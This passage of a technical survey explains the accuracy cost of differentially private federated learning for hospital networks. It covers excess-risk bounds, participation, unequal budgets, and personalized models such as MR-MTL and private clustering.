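| Photographs | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 58.4% | 58.9% |
| Photographs | 1 | 50 | 30 | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Photographs | 5 | 50 | 10 | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| Photographs | 10 | 50 | 10 | 64.1% | 68.6% |
| Tissue | 0.5 | 40 | 30 | 64.5% | 66.3% |
| Tissue | 1 | 40 | 20 | 65.7% | 68.9% |
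| Tissue | 5 | 40 | 10 | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Tissue | 10 | 40 | 10 | 66.6% | 71.8% |

At ε = 5 and 10, DP-FedSOFIM needed four or five times fewer rounds. At ε = 0.5, where hospitals would most like help, it saved few rounds or none, and its gain in final accuracy on photographs was within the variation between runs. At that setting, the early messages are mostly noise, and so is any curvature estimate made from them. Nair and colleagues switched off the curvature step for the first 20 rounds at ε = 0.5.

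Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline here. Its results hardly change between ε = 5 and ε = 10, which suggests that slow steps held it back more than noise did. Other methods with more sophisticated updates improved almost as fast as DP-FedSOFIM in the early rounds. After ten rounds at ε = 10, DP-FedSOFIM reached 61.5% on photographs and 64.3% on tissue images, compared with 61.4% and 63.5% for the best competitor. These competitors took several local steps per round, though, and needed several times as much computing time. The proofs show that DP-FedSOFIM converges, but not that it ends up with a smaller error than plain gradient descent.

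Training for fewer rounds can reduce privacy loss as well as time. The noise in these experiments was enough to keep ε at 5 over 70 rounds. If a network decides beforehand to stop after ten rounds and keeps the same noise, it uses only a seventh of the total ρ, which lowers ε from 5 to about 1.8. Alternatively, it can keep ε = 5 and add 2.6 times less noise in each of the ten rounds.

Before relying on the reported ε values, a hospital should check which noise they are based on. As in Uldp-FL, each client adds only its share of the noise, here a twentieth of the nominal variance. The noise in a single message therefore has a standard deviation 4.5 times smaller than the nominal value, and the hospital has to calculate ε for ISRL-DP from that smaller noise.

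## Estimating the cost in accuracy before training

Theory can give a hospital network a rough idea of what privacy will cost before anyone trains a model. Researchers usually measure the cost as excess risk, which is the trained model's expected loss on new patients minus the lowest expected loss that any model of the same kind could reach. Let $F_i(w)$ be the expected loss of parameters $w$ on hospital $i$'s patients, and let $F$ be the average of the $F_i$ over all $N$ hospitals. For a trained model $\hat w$,

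$$\text{excess risk} = \mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat w)\big] - \min_{w} F(w).$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the noise and over which patients happened to be in the data. Excess risk excludes errors that no model of that kind could avoid. If the best logistic regression predicts readmission badly, a private one with zero excess risk does too.

### The best possible rate for similar hospitals

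Lowy and Razaviyayn worked out the achievable excess risk under ISRL-DP for convex losses. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so training can't get stuck in a separate valley. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, but deep networks don't. Suppose that all hospitals draw their patients from the same population and take part in every round. The lowest excess risk that an algorithm can guarantee is then, apart from constants and logarithms,

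$$LD\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} + \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon\, n\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

- $n$ is the number of records in each hospital, so $nN$ is the total.
- $d$ is the number of parameters.
- $L$ is the greatest possible length of one record's gradient.
- $D$ is the greatest distance between two models in the allowed region.

The statistical term, $1/\sqrt{nN}$, is present even without privacy because a finite set of patients represents the population imperfectly. The privacy term, $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt N)$, comes from the noise. It falls as $1/n$ because one record has less influence in a larger hospital, but only as $1/\sqrt N$ because the hospitals' independent noise cancels only partly.

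Both terms come out of a short calculation for the noisy gradient descent of the previous section. Let $s = \eta R$ be the step size times the number of rounds. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Lowy and Razaviyayn's proof limits the excess risk to

$$\frac{D^2}{s} + sL^2\left(\frac{1}{nN} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2n^2N} + \frac{1}{R}\right).$$

If $s$ is small, training may stop before the parameters get near the best ones, and $D^2/s$ measures the resulting error. A large $s$ makes the model fit its particular patients too closely ($1/(nN)$) and adds more noise ($d/(\varepsilon^2n^2N)$). The $1/R$ term is the error from moving in finite steps, which is negligible with enough rounds. Choosing $s$ to balance the other terms gives the rate above.

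Under central differential privacy, a trusted server adds noise once for all $nN$ records, whereas under local differential privacy each of the $nN$ patients adds noise separately. The table compares the three approaches for ten hospitals with 10,000 records each, a model with 100 parameters, ε = 1, and $LD$ = 1. The statistical term is 0.0032 in every row.

| Guarantee | Privacy term | In the example |
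|---|---|---|
| Central | $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon nN)$ | 0.0001 |
| ISRL-DP | $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt N)$ | 0.0003 |
| Local | $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon\sqrt{nN})$ | 0.03 |

If patients trust their own hospital but not the server, the privacy term is $\sqrt N$ times larger, a factor of about 3. If they don't trust their hospital either, it grows by another factor of $\sqrt n$, which is 100 here. A local method would need a billion patients to reduce its privacy term to 0.0003.

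The formula also shows what a hospital gains by joining. A hospital that trains alone with the same guarantee has $N = 1$, which gives 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011, compared with about 0.0035 for all ten together.

These numbers are rough, partly because the table leaves out the factor $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}$. For δ = 10⁻⁶ this factor is 3.7, which would raise the privacy term from 0.0003 to about 0.0012. A further constant of 3 would make the privacy term as large as the statistical one. The total also scales with $LD$, so $L = 1$ and $D = 10$ would raise it from 0.0035 to 0.035. For comparison, a logistic regression that gives every patient a 50% risk has a loss of 0.69.

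Strongly convex losses allow a faster rate. Such a loss curves upward by at least some amount μ in every direction, for example because the hospitals add a penalty on large weights. The bound is then

$$\frac{L^2}{\mu}\left(\frac{1}{nN} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2n^2N}\right),$$

or 0.00001 and 0.0000001 in the example, times $L^2/\mu$. A weak penalty makes that factor large, and a strong one may rule out the model that predicts best.

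### When privacy costs almost nothing

Privacy hardly affects the total when the privacy term is no larger than the statistical term:

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon n\sqrt N} \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d \le n\varepsilon^2 .$$

In the example, $n\varepsilon^2$ is 10,000, so 100 parameters are well within the limit. Including the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$ lowers the limit to about 720, which is still above 100.

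The condition does not depend on the number of hospitals. Adding hospitals shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the total error falls, but privacy still accounts for the same share of it. Reducing that share requires more records in each hospital, a larger ε or a smaller model. Central privacy allows a larger model, with a limit of $nN\varepsilon^2$, or 100,000 parameters. Under local privacy the limit is $\varepsilon^2$, which at ε = 1 allows a single parameter.

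Large models easily exceed the ISRL-DP limit. The next table gives the privacy term for the same ten hospitals. The statistical term is still 0.0032.

| Parameters | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 100 million | 0.3 | above 1 |

A value above 1 means the accuracy guarantee is no better than for a model chosen without looking at the data. Small hospital networks reach this point with fewer model parameters. With ε = 0.5, a network of four hospitals with 500 records each reaches it at 250,000 parameters.

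The lower rows apply to very wide linear models but not, strictly speaking, to deep networks, whose losses aren't convex. Training only the last layer of an existing network is also a convex problem, and a last layer with 512 inputs and nine outputs has only about 4,600 parameters.

### Why better algorithms can't help much

A poor result from one algorithm wouldn't show that privacy is expensive, because another algorithm might do better. Lowy and Razaviyayn therefore also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm in a broad class, some convex loss and some population of patients force the excess risk up to the rate above, apart from logarithms and some factors that depend on the loss. The proof takes an arbitrary ISRL-DP algorithm and modifies it:

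1. In every round, the modified version randomly reassigns the hospitals' datasets, so that hospital 3's program might run on hospital 7's data.
2. Nobody can then tell whose data produced which message. This strengthens the central privacy guarantee from ε to roughly $\varepsilon/\sqrt N$.
3. Bassily and colleagues had already proved in 2019 that central privacy with budget ε′ and $nN$ records costs at least about $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon' nN)$. Putting in $\varepsilon' = \varepsilon/\sqrt N$ gives $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt N)$.
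4. All hospitals have the same population, so the reassignment doesn't change the expected loss. The original algorithm therefore has the same lower bound.

The modified version exists only for the proof, so nobody has to run it. Earlier results on shuffling covered only participants who each held one record and answered at most one query, so Lowy and Razaviyayn had to extend them to hospitals that hold many records and answer repeated queries.

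The lower bound covers algorithms that query each hospital only once, and "compositional" algorithms that query it many times. An algorithm is compositional if the budgets $\varepsilon_r$ of its separate rounds satisfy

$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1^2 + \dots + \varepsilon_R^2} \le C\varepsilon$$

for some fixed constant $C$. Any algorithm whose privacy proof uses advanced composition meets this with $C = 1$, which includes most of those in the literature. An algorithm that spends the full ε on a fresh batch in every round has $C = \sqrt R$. For convex losses the proof then gives a privacy term $R$ times smaller, so it says much less about such methods.

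Shuffling hides Alice's hospital only if its message could plausibly have come from another hospital, whose records may all be different. The proof therefore also requires many hospitals and an ε of no more than about $1/n$ in each round. With 10,000 records per hospital and 100 rounds, this means about 200 hospitals and a per-round ε near 0.0001, but the earlier worked example used about 0.009 per round.

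For ten hospitals, the older central bound has to be used instead. It applies because ISRL-DP implies central privacy. In the example, the bound implies a privacy term of at least 0.0001, while Lowy and Razaviyayn's algorithm achieves 0.0003. Apart from constants and logarithms, a better algorithm could at best reduce the privacy term to a third of its value, which would barely change the total of 0.0035.

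The bound is also for the worst case. Some real datasets are easier than the ones in the proof, and a hospital may lose less accuracy on them than the bound implies.

### Hospitals with different patients

Hospitals rarely draw their patients from the same population. A children's hospital and a cancer center treat different people, and the best shared model is a compromise between them. Lowy and Razaviyayn's proof relied on a common population to show that a low loss on the training records leads to a low loss on new patients, so they needed another method for hospitals with different populations.

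Their solution in 2021 was to use a fresh batch of records in each of the $R$ rounds, so that every gradient comes from patients the model hasn't seen. The server also adds momentum from earlier steps, which makes the error from having too few rounds fall as $1/R^2$ instead of $1/R$. But a batch of $n/R$ records gives each record $R$ times the weight it would have in a full batch, so the hospital has to add more noise. Writing $p$ for the optimal privacy term $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt N)$ and leaving out constants, the part of the error that depends on the number of rounds is

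$$\frac{1}{R^2} + p\sqrt R .$$

The two terms are equal at $R = p^{-2/5}$, where each is $p^{4/5}$. In the example, this gives about 25 rounds and a privacy term of 0.0016, five times the optimal 0.0003. The result also requires a smooth loss, one whose gradient never changes abruptly. Lowy and Razaviyayn left open whether anyone could close the gap to the optimum.

Gao and colleagues closed it in 2024. Their algorithm solves a series of easier problems on shrinking batches. In phase $i$:

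1. Each hospital takes a batch of $n_i = n/2^i$ records that it has not used before.
2. The hospitals jointly minimize the average loss on these batches plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda_i}{2}\lVert w - w_{i-1}\rVert^2$, which keeps the new model close to the previous phase's result $w_{i-1}$. They use noisy gradient descent with momentum.
3. The result $w_i$ becomes the center for the next phase, where the penalty factor $\lambda_i$ is at least eight times larger and the allowed region correspondingly smaller.

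A hospital with 10,000 records goes through 13 phases, using 5,000 records in the first, 2,500 in the second, and so on. Every record appears in at most one phase, so each phase can use the full ε.

The penalty makes differing populations manageable because it ensures that replacing one record moves the exact solution of a phase only slightly, whichever hospital the record comes from. The solution therefore works almost as well for new patients as for those in the batch. This property was already known, but Gao and colleagues noticed that it doesn't require the records to come from one population. Gradient descent with momentum only has to end up close to the exact solution, so they didn't have to show that it is itself insensitive to single records, which may not be true.

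The noise prevents the hospitals from finding that solution exactly. Apart from a logarithm, their squared distance from it is on average at most about

$$\frac{L^2d}{\lambda_i^2\,n_i^2\,\varepsilon^2N}.$$

Later batches are smaller, which increases the noise, but $\lambda_i$ grows much faster than $n_i$ shrinks. The error therefore at least halves with each phase, and the sum over all phases is about as large as the error of the first few. The total matches the optimal rate for identical hospitals, however much the populations differ.

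The new algorithm also needs far fewer rounds than the earlier optimal one. The table gives orders of magnitude for the example, assuming a smooth loss, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Hospitals' populations | Privacy term | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, reuses records | must be the same | 0.0003 | 100,000 |
| 2021, uses each record once | may differ | 0.0016 | 25 |
| 2024, shrinking batches | may differ | 0.0003 | 18 |

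The algorithm would actually need more than 18 rounds, since it has 13 phases and most of them take several rounds, but a network could complete hundreds. For losses with kinks, such as absolute error, a smoothed version of the algorithm needs about 320 rounds by the same estimate.

When hospitals differ a lot, the number of rounds also matches a lower bound that Woodworth and colleagues proved in 2020 for training without privacy. Gao and colleagues expect that bound to extend to noisy methods, but they haven't proved it.

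They tested the idea by training a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones across 25 silos. Each silo had about 1,700 training images of one odd and one even digit, and they reduced each image to 50 numbers. At every ε they tried, the new method had a lower test error than the 2021 method that uses each record once, both with all silos present and with a random 18 in each round. However, they ran a simplified version without momentum, so the test gives little evidence about the promised reduction in rounds. They also didn't compare the new method with the one that reuses records, which has no guarantee for differing silos but might have done well.

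The theory bounds only the average excess risk, so the shared model can still perform badly for a small group of unusual hospitals even when that average is low.

### Deep networks and other non-convex losses

Lowy and colleagues extended the theory in 2022 to losses that aren't convex. Some of these losses still have no false valleys, because the gradient is large wherever the loss is far from its minimum. In its simplest form, this condition is

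$$\tfrac12\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2 \ge \mu\big(F(w) - \min F\big)$$

for every $w$, and some very wide neural networks satisfy it. The algorithm allows differing populations and needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to κ, the ratio between the loss's steepest curvature and μ. Apart from logarithms and the factor $L^2/\mu$, its excess risk is at most

$$\frac{\kappa}{nN} + \frac{\kappa^2d}{\varepsilon^2n^2N}.$$

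When κ = 1, this is the strongly convex rate. When κ = 100, both terms in the example are 0.001, compared with 0.00001 and 0.0000001 in the strongly convex case. The result is encouraging for well-behaved losses, but hospitals usually can't tell whether their network satisfies the condition or how large κ is.

For a general deep network, no practical algorithm can guarantee a model close to the best one, with or without privacy. Lowy and colleagues therefore bound the length of the gradient at the final model, because a gradient near zero means that small changes to the model no longer improve it. In each cycle of their algorithm, the hospitals first send an ordinary noisy gradient, then only the change in the gradient since the previous model. If the model has moved a short distance, one record can affect this change only slightly, so the hospitals can add less noise.

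With $p$ again standing for $\sqrt d/(\varepsilon n\sqrt N)$, the average squared length of the gradient is of order $p^{4/3}$. The best earlier result was of order $p$, and the lower bound is of order $p^2$. For a model with a million parameters in the example network, $p^{4/3}$, $p$ and $p^2$ come to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.001. The lower bound comes from smooth convex problems, which are easier, so the gap may reflect the difficulty of proving a stronger bound rather than room for a better algorithm. The result also concerns the loss on the training records, and a model with a tiny gradient can still perform badly.

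In tests on digits, photographs and breast cancer data, with ε from 0.75 to 18, the method reduced test error by an average of 1.7% relative to ordinary noisy gradient descent. It never did worse, but it couldn't have done so by much, because ordinary noisy gradient descent is one setting of the method and the researchers picked the best setting each time. The breast cancer test also had only two silos, one with all the malignant cases and one with all the benign ones, unlike any real pair of hospitals.

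### Hospitals that miss rounds

If only $m$ of the $N$ hospitals take part in each round, the server averages fewer noisy messages. The excess-risk bounds of Lowy and Razaviyayn and of Gao and colleagues then grow by a factor of $\sqrt{N/m}$. With five of ten hospitals taking part, the excess risk in the example rises from 0.0035 to about 0.005.

Differences between hospitals make absences more harmful, because the hospitals that happen to be present may not be typical. Suppose each hospital present contributes the gradient of one record. The average gradient then has a variance of at most

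$$\frac1m\left(v^2 + \frac{N-m}{N-1}\,\xi^2\right),$$

where $v^2$ measures the variation between patients within a hospital and $\xi^2$ the variation between hospitals. When everyone takes part, $N - m$ is zero and the differences between hospitals add nothing.

Reshef and Levy (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Convex Optimization*, who give this formula, removed the factor $\sqrt{N/m}$. Earlier algorithms draw new, independent noise for every message. Reshef and Levy instead use a noise-cancellation mechanism, and they set each hospital's noise according to the number of rounds it joins. If the network uses $P$ records in total, the excess risk is of the order

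$$\frac{1}{\sqrt P} + \frac{\sqrt{Nd}}{\varepsilon P},$$

regardless of how many hospitals are present at a time. Using all 100,000 records in the example gives 0.0032 + 0.0003, the same as with full participation.

The method also takes little computation. It uses each record once, for two gradients, so the example needs 200,000 gradient computations. Reshef and Levy report that the work grows as $P^{3/2}$ for Lowy and Razaviyayn's algorithm, or about 32 million here, and as $P^{9/8}$ for Gao and colleagues' algorithm, or about 420,000.

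But each hospital processes only one new record per round. With five hospitals present at a time, going through 100,000 records takes 20,000 rounds. That suits a network limited by computation rather than communication, but hospitals are usually limited by communication. A hospital network with occasional absences would probably do better to accept the factor of $\sqrt{N/m}$, which is only 1.05 when nine of ten hospitals take part.

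All these results assume that absences are random. If the same small hospital keeps dropping out because its computers are old, the model will fit the other hospitals' patients better, and none of the formulas account for that.

### Unequal sizes and budgets

So far every hospital had the same number of records and the same ε. Lowy and Razaviyayn also cover hospitals that differ in their number of records $n_i$ and their privacy parameters $\varepsilon_i$ and $\delta_i$. If all hospitals take part and count equally, the privacy term depends on the average of $1/(n_i\varepsilon_i)^2$, and the statistical term depends on the smallest hospital.

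A small hospital can therefore raise the bound sharply. For a model with 100 parameters, nine hospitals with 10,000 records each and ε = 1 have a bound of about 0.0037. When a tenth hospital with 500 records joins, the bound rises to 0.016, even though the network has more data. The actual error may rise less, since the bound is only an upper limit on the error when all hospitals are weighted equally.

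Hung and Yu show how much an unequal hospital can contribute when the weights are right. Their 2025 work concerns survival analysis, which studies how long it takes until an event such as death or readmission, including for patients who leave the study before it happens. One of their targets is the cumulative hazard, the risk of the event added up over time. They prove that the best achievable error, measured at the worst point of the curve, is about $1/\sqrt{N_S}$ apart from logarithms, where

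$$N_S = \sum_{s}\min\big(n_s,\ n_s^2\varepsilon_s^2\big)$$

is the effective number of patients. Each hospital's estimate gets a weight in proportion to its own part of this sum.

| Patients in the hospital | ε | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 patients |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 patients |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 100 patients |
| 500 | 1 | 500 patients |
| 500 | 0.01 | 25 patients |

Privacy barely reduces a hospital's contribution as long as its ε is at least $1/\sqrt{n_s}$, but below that the contribution falls quickly. This threshold is 0.01 for a hospital with 10,000 patients and about 0.045 for one with 500. With these weights, adding the small hospital to the nine large ones raises $N_S$ from 90,000 to 90,500, so including it helps slightly instead of doing harm.

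The threshold is the condition $d \le n\varepsilon^2$ with $d = 1$, which is surprising because the cumulative hazard is a whole curve rather than a single number. Hung and Yu keep the loss of accuracy this small by organizing the noisy estimates as a tree. Each hospital divides the study period into short intervals and publishes a noisy estimate for each interval, each pair of neighboring intervals, each group of four, and so on. To get the cumulative hazard up to any date, the server adds the estimates for a few of these blocks, using larger ones where possible. With 90,500 effective patients there are 512 intervals, but any point on the curve needs at most nine noisy estimates.

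Survival data make the noise harder to set. Each patient is counted as at risk in every interval until they leave the study, so changing one record can alter many estimates. To limit this effect, the algorithm never divides by too small a number of patients at risk.

Hung and Yu also prove nearly matching upper and lower bounds for Cox regression, the standard model of how patient characteristics affect the hazard. For the cumulative hazard, they assume that all hospitals' patients come from the same population, that patients leave for reasons unrelated to the event, and that a fair share remain until the end of the study. A hospice and a general hospital would badly violate the first assumption.

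### Comparing the theory with small experiments

Lowy and Razaviyayn compared noisy gradient descent with noisy local training on three datasets. In local training, each silo takes many steps on its own before reporting.

| | Digits | Insurance | Obesity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | tell odd from even | predict a person's medical costs | predict one of seven weight classes |
| Data | 1,238 training images per silo, 50 numbers each | 1,338 records, seven parameters | 2,111 records, 17 attributes |
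| Silos | 25, each with one odd and one even digit | several numbers of silos, split by cost | seven, each with one weight class |
| ε tested | 0.75 to 18 | 0.125 to 3 | 0.5 to 9 |
| Repetitions | 20 | 20 | 3 |

On the digits, noisy gradient descent beat noisy local training, and at ε = 12 and above it also beat local training without noise. On the insurance data, the error of noisy gradient descent at ε = 1 was usually 30–40% lower than that of predicting the average cost for everyone. At ε = 2 and above, it was about as accurate as local training without noise. On the obesity data, it did 10–30% better than noisy local training at all privacy levels.

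The advantage over noisy local training arises because local training uses one record per step, so a record that takes part has its full effect instead of being averaged with others. For $K$ local steps per round, this requires noise with $\sqrt K$ times the standard deviation. With three insurance silos at ε = 1, $K$ is about 30, so each local step has roughly 5.5 times as much noise. Local training performed better in some insurance settings as ε approached 3, where noise matters less.

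The condition for a small loss of accuracy fits the insurance results reasonably well. With three silos, each has about 360 training records, so $n\varepsilon^2$ is 360 at ε = 1 and less than 6 at ε = 0.125. For seven parameters, it needs to be about 80, including the factor $\ln(1/\delta)$. Privacy should therefore reduce accuracy only a little at ε = 1 and a lot at ε = 0.125. In the experiments, the private model beat the average-cost prediction at most privacy levels, but not in some settings with ε near zero.

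The results on the digits show that the condition is a poor guide to exact values of ε. By the same calculation, privacy should reduce accuracy only slightly once ε reaches about 0.75, yet the private method needed ε = 12 to overtake local training without noise. Neither figure isolates the accuracy lost to privacy, because the two methods differ in more than the noise. Local training also tends to do badly when silos are very different, so overtaking its noiseless version is less impressive than it sounds. Comparing the private method with the same gradient descent without noise would have been more informative.

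All three tests also used extremely different silos, while the proof of the algorithm's optimal rate assumes that the silos are alike. The good results suggest that the algorithm also works when this assumption fails, but they don't test the rate itself. To test it, the researchers would have had to vary the number of parameters and the records per silo separately and check whether the error changed as predicted.

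The reported ε is also too low because, as Lowy and Razaviyayn acknowledge, they didn't protect the preprocessing or the choice of settings. For each insurance trial, they ran each of the 50 combinations of ten step sizes and five clipping bounds three times and chose the combination with the lowest average training error. A hospital would have to count such tuning against its privacy budget or do it on public data.

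Before committing its records, a network can get a better estimate than the formulas or these tests provide. It can split a public or synthetic dataset into silos of the right sizes and train the planned model twice, with and without the noise that its privacy accounting requires. The difference in accuracy includes the effect of the constants that the theory leaves out, but it is a reliable estimate only if the test data closely resemble the hospitals' patient data.

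## Choosing between one shared model and a model for each hospital

A children's hospital that joins a network gets a model fitted to everyone's patients, but it needs one fitted to its own. It could train alone instead. If it wants to release the resulting model, both options use the same privacy budget, ε, because the hospital computes equally noisy gradients either way. Joining averages away much of the noise that training alone would leave in the model, but it also fits the model to patients unlike the hospital's own. The better choice therefore depends on ε as well as on how much the hospitals differ.

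### Where joint training overtakes training alone

Liu and colleagues compared the two options on four datasets, giving every silo the same ε.

| Dataset | Silos | Training records per silo | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 23 road sensors | 872–1,933 | tell two types of vehicle apart |
| School | 139 schools | 15–175 | predict exam scores |
| GLEAM | 38 people wearing smart glasses | 699–776 | detect whether the wearer is eating |
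| CIFAR-10 | 30 simulated silos, each with five of ten classes | 1,515–1,839 | classify everyday photographs |

Joint training tended to do better at small ε, and separate training caught up as ε grew. Where the two were close, at an ε of about 0.5 for the vehicles, 1.5 for the glasses and 6 for the schools, a compromise between them (mean regularization, explained below) did better than both.

These values differ twelvefold, but much of the difference comes from the number of records. Privacy noise in an average shrinks as $1/(n\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of records in the silo. At the three values, $n\varepsilon$ is about 440 to 970 for the sensors, 1,100 for the glasses and 530 for a school of average size. A hospital with 10,000 patients would reach that range at an ε of around 0.1 or below, if its model were as simple and its network as varied as in these examples. At a larger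 ε, privacy noise alone would give it little reason to join a shared model.

Smaller silos have more reason to join in training a shared model. When Liu and colleagues trained on only 20% of each school's records, joint training beat the personalized methods. The school results use δ = 0.001, which is lax for a school with 175 students.

A further test used brain scans from nine scanners, each treated as a silo with 45 to 2,685 training images. The task was to predict a measure used in Alzheimer's research. The scanners differed so much that training a separate model for each one was best at most values of ε. The compromise helped slightly, and only in a narrow range around ε = 4.

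### Why adapting the shared model afterwards can fail

Without privacy noise, fine-tuning is a simple way to get a model for each hospital. The hospitals train a shared model together, then each continues training it on its own records. Liu and colleagues tried this with privacy noise on the vehicle data. Once the sensors stopped averaging their updates, each further step added noise that averaging no longer canceled, and accuracy could fall back to roughly that of each sensor training alone. The same thing happened when the sensors switched to local training after 25%, 50% or 75% of the rounds.

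Fine-tuning doesn't always fail. It beat training alone on the CIFAR-10 photographs, for example.

The problem also arises only if the hospital's final model has to be private, which ISRL-DP doesn't require. A hospital that keeps its model in-house can fine-tune it without noise. But it can also train alone without noise, so joining is worthwhile only if it produces a better model than this local training, which is a much stronger baseline than the one in these experiments.

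Bietti, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Personalization Improves Privacy-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Federated Learning*, study a similar situation for individual users. In their setting, local learning does not reduce privacy, and only the shared model needs noise. They prove that coordinating local learning with the shared model can improve the tradeoff between accuracy and privacy.

### Pulling each hospital's model towards the average

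A hospital that wants to publish or sell its own model needs a method that keeps averaging the noise until the end of training. Liu and colleagues recommend mean-regularized multi-task learning (MR-MTL), an existing technique in which every hospital keeps its own parameters $w_k$ and pays a penalty for straying from the average $\bar w$ of all the hospitals' models:

$$\min_{w_k}\; F_k(w_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w_k - \bar w\rVert^2 .$$

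Here $F_k$ is the loss on hospital $k$'s records. In each round, the server sends out $\bar w$, and the hospital takes steps of the form

$$w_k \leftarrow w_k - \eta\,\big(\tilde g_k + \lambda\,(w_k - \bar w)\big),$$

where $\tilde g_k$ is its noisy gradient and η the step size. It then reports how far its model has moved, and the server updates the average.

With λ = 0, each hospital trains alone. A larger λ pulls the models closer together, so each benefits more from the noise reduction. For a fixed λ, this causes no additional privacy loss, because both $w_k$ and $\bar w$ are computed from gradients that already contain noise.

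Some methods more elaborate than MR-MTL performed worse because they use the records more often. Ditto, a well-known alternative, trains a shared model and a personal model side by side. This doubles the number of passes over the data, so the same privacy budget requires about $\sqrt2$ times as much noise per step. Clustering methods use part of the budget each time they privately choose a cluster.

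At very small ε, MR-MTL needs a large λ, but then the pull toward the average model outweighs the gradient, and training stalls before the hospitals' models become as good as a jointly trained one. On the vehicle data, MR-MTL could do worse than ordinary joint training at ε = 0.1 and 0.2.

### How strong the pull should be

Liu and colleagues worked out the best λ for a much simpler task, in which each hospital estimates a single number. Suppose $N$ hospitals each want to know their own long-run readmission rate $m_k$, in percentage points. Hospital $k$ computes a noisy rate $y_k = m_k + e_k$ from its records. The error $e_k$ has variance

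$$v = \frac{s^2}{n} + \sigma^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance between patients and $\sigma^2$ that of the privacy noise. The true rates vary between hospitals with variance $\tau^2$.

For this task, the loss is half the squared distance to $y_k$. Setting the derivative of loss plus penalty to zero gives the estimate

$$\hat m_k = \frac{y_k + \lambda\,\bar y}{1+\lambda},$$

a weighted average of the hospital's own rate and the network's. Writing bars for averages over the hospitals, its error is

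$$\hat m_k - m_k = \bar e + \frac{(e_k - \bar e) - \lambda\,(m_k - \bar m)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The terms $\bar e$, $e_k - \bar e$ and $m_k - \bar m$ are uncorrelated. Their variances are $v/N$, $(1-1/N)\,v$ and $(1-1/N)\,\tau^2$, so the expected squared error is

$$E(\lambda) = \frac{v}{N} + \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\frac{v+\lambda^2\tau^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

The derivative is zero when $\lambda\tau^2 = v$. The best strength is therefore

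$$\lambda^* = \frac{v}{\tau^2},$$

the variance of a hospital's own error divided by the variance between hospitals. The table shows the squared errors for ten hospitals with $\tau^2 = 1$.

| Own error variance $v$ | Best λ | Training alone | One shared model | MR-MTL at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

When both variances are 1, the best estimate for a hospital gives equal weight to its own rate and the network's, which reduces its typical error from 1 percentage point to 0.74. If nearly all of $v$ is privacy noise, halving ε raises $v$ from 1 to about 4. The hospital should then give its own rate only roughly a fifth of the weight, and a single shared model is almost as good as the weighted average.

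MR-MTL helps most when training alone and joint training are equally good, which fits the experiments. Even then, according to the formula, the best λ can at most halve the squared error of the better of the two, so finding λ must add little overhead.

Hospitals with different amounts of noise should use different values of λ. Suppose nine hospitals have $v = 1$ and a small tenth one has $v = 4$. Liu and colleagues' extended formula gives a λ of about 5.7 for the small hospital and about 0.97 for the others. The small hospital's squared error falls from 4 to 0.94. The others have an error of 0.56, compared with 0.55 in a network where every hospital has $v = 1$, so they lose little by admitting the small one.

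Real training is more complicated than estimating one number. The analysis leaves out how noise builds up over many rounds, how often the hospitals communicate, and how their models drift apart between reports. It also assumes that clipping has no effect, and it doesn't cover networks with more parameters than records. The formula helps a hospital judge which way λ should move when ε or the number of records changes, but the hospital can't rely on the value it gives to train a deep network.

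### When hospitals fall into groups

The one-number model also assumes that the hospitals' models vary around a single center. If half the hospitals treat children and half treat adults, the average of all their models may suit neither group.

*Differentially Private Clustered Federated Learning* (Malekmohammadi, Taik and Farnadi, 2024) tested MR-MTL in such a case. Its 21 silos of images were in groups of three, six, six and six, and each group had its own rotation of the images or its own labeling. MR-MTL did about as well as having each silo train alone, because it pulled every model towards an average over all the groups.

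The paper's own method, R-DPCFL, did better by finding the groups of silos and averaging only within them. In the first round, each silo uses all its records at once, which makes its update much less noisy. The server sorts these updates into groups. Later, each silo privately chooses the group model that fits it best. The results came close to those of a method given the true groups from the start. An older clustering method often sorted silos wrongly and sometimes did worse than having each silo train alone.

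MR-MTL can also work within groups. Liu and colleagues tested this on 40 silos of handwritten digits in four rotations. They spent the first 5% of the rounds on private clustering and then pulled each model towards its group's average. This method matched clustering alone when the silos within a group were alike, and it remained the best method as they made those silos more different. Hospitals that suspect they fall into a few clear groups should look for those groups before choosing λ.

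Li and colleagues give a theoretical answer to the question of whom to learn from. To estimate one hospital's mean, the best achievable error is, apart from constants and logarithms,

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_0}}+\frac{1}{n_0\varepsilon},\;\; h+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_S}}\right).$$

The hospital has $n_0$ patients, $h is the largest difference between its mean and the mean of any hospital it learns from, and $N_S$ is the effective number of patients, defined earlier for survival analysis. The method selects similar hospitals without knowing $h$ beforehand.

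The earlier network has nine hospitals with 10,000 patients each and one with 500. At ε = 1, the small hospital gains from joining if $h$ is below about 0.04 standard deviations of the patients' values, and a large one gains if $h$ is below 0.007. At ε = 0.01, these limits rise to about 0.24 and 0.017. Stronger privacy makes it worthwhile to learn from less similar hospitals, especially for a small hospital.

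### What it costs to find λ

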